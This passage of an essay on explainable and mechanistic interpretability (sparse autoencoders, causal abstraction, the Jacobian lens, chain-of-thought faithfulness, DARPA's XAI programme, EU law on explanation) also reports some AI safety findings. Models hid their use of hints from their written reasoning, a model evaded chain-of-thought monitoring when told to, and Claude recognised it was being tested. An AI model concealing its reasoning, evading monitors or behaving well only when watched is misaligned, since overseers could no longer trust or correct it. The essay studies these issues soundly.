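*z* = σ(*xW*₁ + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *zW*₂ + *b*₂.

The first step turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, and the function σ sets small values to zero. The second step tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. Training minimises

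‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀,

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of entries in *z* that are not zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of units at once, and no single unit would need to mean anything. With it, switching on another unit is worthwhile only if that reduces the squared error by more than λ. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 units, of which only about ten are active at a time.

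A *feature* is one of these units, together with the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. People or language models label the features.

A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries information from input to output and produces some behaviour. To trace one, researchers can replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features. They then graph which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. The substitute is approximate, so they need to check the graph by intervening on the original network.

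Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes an example from the company Goodfire. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Researchers used such a graph to pick out 18 neurons. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

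The result can depend on how a neuron is "removed". *Zero ablation* sets its activation to zero, *resampling* replaces it with the activation from some other input, and *patching* copies the activation from an input chosen for the purpose. Yavuz selected twelve neurons in a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the twelve neurons from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore seem to help the model answer without carrying much information about which capital is correct.

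### Causal abstraction

An intervention can show that some neurons matter. To show that they carry out a particular step, a researcher has to predict what each intervention will do. *Causal abstraction* makes this precise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a framework for giving a complex system a simpler causal explanation that is consistent with its detailed causal structure. Both the network and the simpler description are structural causal models, the kind of model that Karimi uses. A mapping, τ, translates the network's activations into the variables of the description, and the description is correct if translating before or after a step gives the same result:

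τ(what the network computes from its activations) = what the description computes from τ(the activations).

This must still hold under interventions. The standard test is the *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from a second input, makes the corresponding change in the description, and compares the two outputs. The share of tests in which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

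The loan model is small enough to test completely. Suppose that the bank calculates its scores with a tiny network that has one hidden neuron, *b*:

*b* = max(0, *H* + *D* − 1), score = 40 + 24*I* + 36*b*.

As before, the proposed description is that the network computes whether the applicant is a sound borrower, meaning one with a clean history and low debt, and adds 36 points if so. The mapping translates *b* = 1 as "sound borrower" and *b* = 0 as "not a sound borrower".

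For the refused applicant, *b* is 0 and the score is 40. If we change *b* to 1, its value for the reference applicant, the network outputs 76. The description also gives 76 for someone who counts as a sound borrower but has no steady income. With eight kinds of applicant there are 64 such tests, and the network and the description agree on all of them.

A second network could give every applicant the same score in a different way:

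*h* = *H*, *m* = max(0, *H* − *D*), score = 40 + 24*I* + 36*h* − 36*m*.

The second network adds 36 points for a clean history and subtracts them again if the applicant has high debt. The two networks give every applicant the same score and have identical Shapley values, but an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose someone claims that, in the second network, *m* stores whether an applicant is a sound borrower. Copying *m* from the reference applicant to the refused applicant should then raise the refused applicant's score to 76. It stays at 40 because *m* is 0 for both applicants. The claim holds only for *h* and *m* together.

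*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this framework as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability and uses it to describe many of the field's methods in one language, including patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. Like Karimi's proposal, the framework defines when an explanation is correct. It also supplies an experiment that could show an explanation to be wrong, which strengthens the case for calling it a theory. In large models, researchers usually look for an approximate match instead of a perfect one.

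But causal abstraction does not help anyone find the explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. The framework is a theory of what makes an explanation correct, so it would remain valid whatever language models turned out to be doing inside. A theory of language models would have to come from claims about them that evidence could refute, such as the linear representation hypothesis.

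### Several explanations for one network

Two descriptions fit the second loan network perfectly. The first is that it adds points for sound borrowers, and the second is that it adds points for a clean history and removes them if the borrower has high debt. Having two descriptions is harmless here because the first is a less detailed version of the second.

Méloux and colleagues found conflicting descriptions of the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to calculate this is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check for the first without the second, then the second without the first. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of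 about 536 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both achieved perfect accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Researchers have few ways to rule out rival explanations of a network with two inputs, so the problem might be less severe in models that do more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall noticeably further beyond four functions.

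Yavuz found a version of the problem in real language models, using questions that require an intermediate answer, like the *Lion King* riddle. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. Three small models then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the original one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed which answer ranked higher. A researcher who found only one might have mistaken it for the whole mechanism. However, part of the effect was disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the original answer.

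One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions for every possible experiment. Rival circuits, however, may agree only on the inputs that researchers have tried. They could then make different predictions about how the network will fail on an unfamiliar input, and at most one of them would be right.

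### Are features more than a convenience?

The definition of a feature has a similar weakness. Researchers have to choose the number of units and the value of λ, and both affect which features appear. A larger autoencoder might split a feature for dogs into separate ones for poodles and terriers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting, duplication and instability between training runs among the known failings of sparse autoencoders. Some representations may not divide naturally into features. Researchers can describe a language model's record of its position in a document either as a family of separate features or as one continuous curve.

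Nobody has a list of true features to compare against, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests what features can do. It uses two tasks and hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *detection*, a method must recognise texts that contain the concept. In *steering*, it must make the model include the concept in its answer while still following the user's instruction in fluent English.

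| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, which simply asks a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

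Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activations for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

The poor steering scores are a problem for engineers but are weaker evidence about the theory, because a method can steer a model without explaining it. Asking a model to mention a bridge works well, for example, but explains nothing about how the model represents bridges. The detection scores matter more, because a feature that represents a concept ought to be active when the concept is present. Bad labels caused much of the poor detection, since using examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Even then, sparse autoencoders had no practical advantage over counting words. Difference in means also relies on a single direction, so its success at detection supports the linear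 representation hypothesis. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find directions than against the existence of those directions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods in its own tests, and it gave the technique lower priority.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to tags users had put on online forum posts. With these labels, features steered a model almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches in each set and favoured common topics, and prompting also worked better with these simpler labels. Their result shows that some features have effects that match their labels, but not that a typical feature does.

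Some researchers have responded to such disappointments by changing the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful safety interventions and judges methods on proxy tasks. The pragmatic approach makes failure easier to recognise, because methods can be compared with a simple baseline, but it has much less claim to be a theory.

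### Words that a model has not written

The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues are among the strongest evidence that researchers can still find general principles. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how the activations in one layer tend to affect what the model writes later. For each layer they calculate

*J* = the average of ∂(activations in the final layer) / ∂(activations in this layer),

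taken over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a particular set of activations, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model write, now or later.

For the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 prompts that require an intermediate step. Claude gave the answer that fit the swap in 54% to 70% of cases, depending on the version.

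This partly answers the complaint that features are undefined. A direction's average effect on the word "spider" defines it as the "spider" direction, so nobody has to guess its label. But the match with a simple causal description is still far from perfect. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as "France" for "China", on prompts that asked for different facts about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

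Gurnee and colleagues also tested predictions from neuroscience. According to *global workspace theory*, most processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, but a small selection of information becomes available to all of them for speech and deliberate reasoning. If the word directions play a similar role in Claude, they should matter when it reports or reasons about something, but not when it does something routine. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were much the same for seven other passages. Anthropic reports that when its researchers stopped Claude from using these representations altogether, it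 still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

The prediction is harder to refute than it looks, because it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks are routine. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as a task that does not need these representations, but then the prediction would be true by definition.

Another of their predictions could easily have failed. If Claude reasons with representations of words that it might write, then changing what it would write if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. The researchers trained it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations. Removing the newly implanted representations largely reversed the improvement, which supports the researchers' explanation over the possibility that any training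 on ethical statements would have helped.

This could become part of a theory of how language models reason, but it covers only a little of what happens inside them. The word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The lens gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the network, and in its basic form it misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The company that makes the model also ran the main experiments. *J-Space*, an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but independent researchers would need to repeat the main experiments to confirm the larger claims.

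### Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This can help explain the answer, since it is in plain language and the model uses the tokens it has written to produce the next ones. But it may leave out things that affected the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 straight away, without writing the intermediate results. The lens showed those results, 21 and then 42, in successive layers.

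Researchers test the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing the question or the reasoning and observing the effect. In one common test, they add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer. Anthropic's researchers ran such tests in 2025 and found that models often used hints without mentioning them. Another test deletes or alters part of the reasoning. If the answer never changes, the model probably did not depend on that part.

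A bank could use the first kind of test on a language model that assesses loan applications by changing only the applicant's postcode and running the model again. If the decision changed but the written reasoning cited low income both times, the reasoning would be unfaithful, however sensible it sounded. The test only detects influences that someone thinks to test, so passing it for postcodes would show nothing about names or dates of birth.

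*Monitorability*, a related but less demanding property, is the degree to which someone who reads the reasoning can detect that a model is misbehaving. Reasoning can leave out a great deal and still reveal a plan to cheat on a test. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that monitorability can fall as models become more capable. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that the model hides its reasoning in ordinary use. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design, which passes activations through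 the same layers repeatedly, and that this could eventually lead to models whose reasoning steps nobody can read.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their chains of thought. The Jacobian lens is one candidate. During some safety evaluations of Claude, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When researchers removed the representations corresponding to these words, Claude sometimes behaved worse, so its good behaviour had partly depended on them. This check requires access to the model's activations, so neither a bank that rents a language model nor an applicant the bank refuses could run it.

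## Is explainable AI a research programme, and is it advancing?

Explainable AI was once a research programme in the everyday sense. DARPA announced its XAI programme in 2016, started it in May 2017 and ran it until 2021. According to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the aims were to produce more explainable models that still predict well and to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. DARPA had military users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's alerts to investigate, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

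Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe three strategies. Some teams modified neural networks to learn more explainable features or added a second network that wrote explanations. Others built interpretable or causal models. A third approach treated any model as a black box and inferred a simpler model from its behaviour, as LIME does. Eleven teams developed systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Few papers in the field test their methods on people, but the programme's evaluation plan compared people who saw full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used a standard system that could not explain itself. It measured their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted it when they should.

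Researchers were already building systems that explained themselves in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system from that decade, diagnosed bacterial infections with if-then rules. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), it could show a user the chain of rules that had led to its conclusion. This trace is completely faithful, because the system reasons only by those rules. But in the early 1980s the computer scientist William Clancey doubted that the rules were enough for teaching. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA, reports his view that a system should separate its medical knowledge, its reasoning strategy and the justification for its inferences. MYCIN's successor, NEOMYCIN, could also explain its strategy, though perhaps in more detail than users wanted. Clancey later joined the psychology group of DARPA's programme, and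 lists his work for it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. This precedent suggests that faithful explanations would not be enough for neural networks either, even if researchers could overcome the difficulty of producing them.

### What DARPA's programme claimed

In July 2021, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised the results for DARPA. About 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, although the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them perform worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. Letting users advise a self-driving car through written rules raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

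Turek also concluded that explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough for them to help. Stated this way, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because whenever an explanation doesn't help, anyone can say the task was too easy. Researchers could test the claim if they specified in advance which tasks were difficult enough.

The claim about wrong answers is easier to test, and it held for only one of the three tasks in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

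The programme also seems to have served developers better than its original audience. Gunning and Aha defined that audience as end users who depend on the system's output, but two of Turek's main examples concern improving or repairing models. One, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with evidence from its training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The other detects classifiers sabotaged with a hidden trigger.

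### Is there a hard core?

DARPA's programme was a project to build a toolkit. DARPA wanted "a portfolio of methods" that would give developers a range of options, and promised a library of software tools at the end. A research programme in Lakatos's sense needs a hard core of shared assumptions, which DARPA did not require. Teams could take part even if they disagreed about whether anyone can explain a black box.

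The rest of the field shares little more. Nearly everyone in it assumes that people need to understand models and that research can help, but this is too vague to yield predictions, and the more specific assumptions conflict. The two camps that Madsen and colleagues describe disagree about whether anyone can explain a black box. They also disagree about performance. One camp expects interpretable models to perform as well as black boxes, while the other expects black boxes to be useful for a wider range of tasks.

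These assumptions give each camp its own core. The study of network internals has another, the assumption that a network's computation divides into parts that people can understand. Explainable AI is therefore at most a family of research programmes, some of which are rivals.

The rivals disagree about facts that experiments could settle. DARPA's planners drew a graph in which the most accurate kinds of model were the least explainable, but they labelled it "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea rather than measured data. Madsen and colleagues, citing Rudin, reply that this trade-off need not occur in practice.

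### What the papers contain

The broadest evidence of what researchers produce comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who classified 617 papers. They searched the abstracts of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the papers mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of those. The main text dates the papers to 2023 and 2024, though the results by conference also include ICLR 2025. As a check, they repeated the procedure on a computer-vision conference, CVPR, and a language-processing conference, ACL.

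| Share of papers that claim to | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| propose a new method as their main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| show a practical benefit, such as a repaired model | 76% | 85% | 86% |
| test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| define explainability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| include a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of only 25 randomly chosen questions, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for the low figures. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, the result would be about 10% even if no paper contained a formal definition. The 77% figure is safer because errors of that size would still leave a large majority.

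The questions also concern what papers claim rather than what they achieve. Three-quarters claim a practical benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Moshkovitz and colleagues' statement that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", unless many of those benefits occur only in the laboratory. About half claim to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and a quarter about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, so the survey covers much more than the post-hoc methods its authors criticise.

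None of the 20 questions covers whether a paper made a new prediction that proved correct, so the survey can't settle whether the field is progressing by Lakatos's test. It shows that researchers mainly produce new methods. Each method might reveal facts about models that earlier ones missed, which would be progress, or the field might be replacing one unreliable method with another.

Researchers are paying more attention to mechanistic interpretability. Within a year, the share of papers on it rose from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share on feature attribution fell at NeurIPS and barely changed at the other two conferences.

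### Rebuilding the foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before they had settled what the methods were for. They offer a checklist of five questions about any new paper:

1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test whether the explanation is faithful, in a way that fits the stated aim?
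4. Does it describe a concrete use, beyond a vague promise such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the method with people in the intended setting, or with a substitute that researchers have validated?

Counterfactual explanations do well on much of this list. Their aim is precise, a bank can check each one by running its model again, and a rejected loan applicant can easily see their use. The last question is harder to answer, because there is little evidence on whether applicants who act on these explanations later get a loan.

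This example also shows a limit of the diagnosis, because precise definitions make failures easier to recognise but don't ensure that a method is useful. Counterfactuals have had a precise definition since 2017, and Shapley values have had axioms for even longer, yet neither has settled which explanation a person should receive. Moshkovitz and colleagues seem aware of this, since they also want researchers to test automated metrics against human performance on a particular task, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

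Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainable AI should not put off its foundations, even though deep learning advanced for years before it had a theory. They say that shared benchmarks gave deep learning a clear sign of progress, which explainable AI lacks, so more methods will probably add to the confusion.

The reply is convincing about faithfulness, since changing the details of a test can reverse the ranking of methods. It is less convincing about debugging, where developers can measure whether a repaired model works better on new data. Debugging lacks a shared set of faulty models for comparing explanation methods with simpler checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues' own list of the field's open problems includes the search for an equivalent of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that served as a common test for image classifiers. Building such a test would take both foundational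 work and the kind of trial and error that helped deep learning.

### Replacing explanation with verification

Afroogh and colleagues think that repairs may make matters worse. They attribute the field's failures to two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. Despite the broad title *Beyond Explainable AI*, they criticise only post-hoc explanations intended to give users of complex models an appropriate level of trust, which was DARPA's aim. They accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

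Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation that captures a network's workings overwhelms its users, while one that users can follow misrepresents the network. They call this the deep-superficial paradox. Like their argument about faithfulness, it is a strong objection to explanations of a whole network but a much weaker one to a local explanation, such as a counterfactual. They could correctly reply that a counterfactual is incomplete, but the applicant did not ask for a complete account.

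The confusions they describe are more damaging. Methods produce facts about an algorithm, which users interpret as beliefs and reasons, or as facts about the world. For example, a radiologist may take a bright region on a heat map for diseased tissue when the model was responding to an imaging artefact.

Their evidence against explanations as a source of trust is also strong. In one study they cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In another, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused the harm.

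Some of the evidence suggests that explanations should be improved rather than abandoned. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, such as pointing to surface features of the input. The rarest systems, which let users interact with them and adapted in response, contributed most to understanding.

The proposed replacement has four parts:

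- *Interactive AI*, in which communities of experts test a system's outputs and certify it for use;
- *AI epistemology*, which would supply scientific foundations;
- *User-sensible AI*, which adapts systems to particular groups of users;
- *Model-centred interpretability*, which studies how models work without claiming to explain the world.

The last part keeps much of what researchers already do, so the main change is to rely on verification where users now get explanations. Afroogh and colleagues compare relying on verification to prescribing acetaminophen, which doctors have done safely for decades because trials showed it works, although nobody fully understands how.

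The comparison supports using verification to decide whether to deploy a model, but verification doesn't help an applicant who is refused. Tests might show that a bank's model predicts repayment correctly for 95% of people, without showing an applicant whether they are among the other 5% or what they could change. Patients can also often see whether a painkiller has worked, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The failure of explanations is not evidence that certification works, and certified systems would need the same experiments with users that exposed the weaknesses of explanations.

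### New paradigms

Madsen and colleagues agree that the existing approaches have failed, including the interpretable models that critics of post-hoc explanation usually recommend. Many supposedly interpretable networks are only partly interpretable. For example, a network may answer a question by calling smaller networks with names such as "find" and "filter". The sequence of calls is easy to read, but each smaller network is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

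They point to three newer approaches, all of which leave the architecture free but train the model with explanation in mind.

In the first, developers train a model so that some explanation method becomes faithful to it. Early versions trained one network to select the important inputs and another to make a prediction from them, but the first network could signal the answer through its choice of inputs. In a lending system, it might pass on only "income" when the right answer was approval and only "debt" when it was refusal. The second network could then predict perfectly based only on which input it received, and the selected input would reveal nothing about why the applicant deserved the loan. Later versions train the networks separately to prevent this.

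In the second approach, developers make faithfulness easy to measure. They train a language model on texts with missing words, so that deleting words no longer produces an unfamiliar input, which is a common flaw of deletion tests. A search can then find the explanation with the best score. Madsen and colleagues report that this works with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Some ambiguity remains, since deletion tests gave conflicting results even for the loan model, where every altered applicant is realistic.

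In the third approach, a model explains itself in words, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous. People train the model on examples of good explanations without knowing how it works inside, so it learns to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. As of 2024, they knew of no solution.

They present these approaches as proof that alternatives are possible, and admit that only hindsight can show which will matter. The evidence supports that modest claim. The first two approaches also imply a prediction that could prove false, that training can make explanations faithful, or at least measurably so, without making the model less accurate. If this holds for large current models, which are far larger than RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, it would be the kind of success that Lakatos asked for.

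### Two different records

Post-hoc explanations of single models have sometimes led to predictions that came true. In 2016, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier implied that the classifier would work better on text from other sources if it ignored certain words, and it did. But in a progressive programme, later theories predict things that earlier ones could not, and it is hard to name a fact about a model that the newest attribution methods predicted and LIME would have missed. The best predictions since 2016 are about the methods themselves, such as which will score best on a given deletion test.

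When an explanation method has failed, researchers have usually proposed another. Madsen and colleagues describe a trend of "oscillating between proposing new explanation methods and debunking them". Lakatos would accept researchers keeping their core assumption and replacing a failed method, provided that the replacement predicts more, but in this field it seldom has. Research on post-hoc explanation has therefore advanced the theory of its limits, and the methods remain useful for finding faults, but as a programme for explaining black boxes it looks closer to degenerating than to progressive.

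Mechanistic interpretability has a better record, though a short one. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly exempt it from their criticism, which is aimed at methods that promise to help users, not at research meant to advance the science of deep learning. Its researchers have also changed tools after a failure, as when sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. But their later work made new predictions, such as how Claude would be affected by replacing "spider" with "ant" and by training it on what it would say if interrupted. Both predictions came true, and nobody could have derived them from a list of important input words.

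Caution is warranted because similar swaps failed in a large share of cases and the company that makes the model ran the main experiments. In addition, multiple circuits explain one small network equally well, which casts doubt on the core assumption, since researchers may be choosing one convenient division into parts from among many.

Earlier work on network internals was disappointing. In *probing*, researchers train a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations. They applied it to the model BERT so often that the work became known as BERTology. Madsen and colleagues cite later studies in which untrained models or randomised data gave equally high correlations with such properties, so a successful probe does not necessarily show that the model had learned any grammar. Mechanistic interpretability is progressive judging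 by its recent predictions, but this verdict could change within a few years if other laboratories cannot replicate the results.

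## What explanations does the law require?

Most legal duties to explain AI concern decisions about people, and few require anyone to explain a whole model. An applicant who is refused a loan can demand reasons in both the European Union and the United States, though the two legal systems define an adequate reason differently. Other duties require the company that supplies a model to give explanations to the bank that uses it, or the bank to give them to its regulator.

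### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

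Article 15(1)(h) adds a duty to explain. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must on request provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

These duties depend on who made the decision, which is unclear when a bank buys its scores from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

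The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A narrower reading would have left applicants unable to get an explanation. The credit agency would owe none because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

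The ruling also means that a credit agency needs one of the three exceptions to calculate such scores, since the court reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. But whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 70, the score plainly determines the outcome. If loan officers often approve people who score 60 and refuse people who score 80, it probably doesn't, and an applicant may be unable to rely on these rights.

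### What the explanation must contain

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, in the preamble, so some scholars concluded that people had a right only to more general information. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also gave her a score that implied very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

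An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The Vienna authorities nevertheless declined to enforce the ruling, on the ground that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to decide what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
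- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The CJEU, by contrast, found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. However complex the system, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had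 described to CK, it had to explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An agency that cites low income when the postcode lowered the score has not complied, even if its letter is plausible and readable.

The court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but national courts will decide case by case. A counterfactual alone may omit something the court wants people to know. For the refused applicant in the loan model, it would include history and debt but not income, which the bank also used.

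Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company cannot set that limit alone. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to disclose. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

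### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and certain AI systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

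Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require every system to have them.

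Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article gives a loan applicant any rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, requires deployers to give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

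This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it still applies when a loan officer makes the final decision, but it may be narrower in another. A bank might reply, "Our system gave you 40 points, we require 70, and an officer confirmed the refusal." The reply describes the system's role, but it is unclear whether the "main elements" of the decision also include the reasons for the 40 points. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for the article, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, the bank's reply falls short because the applicant can dispute only the arithmetic.

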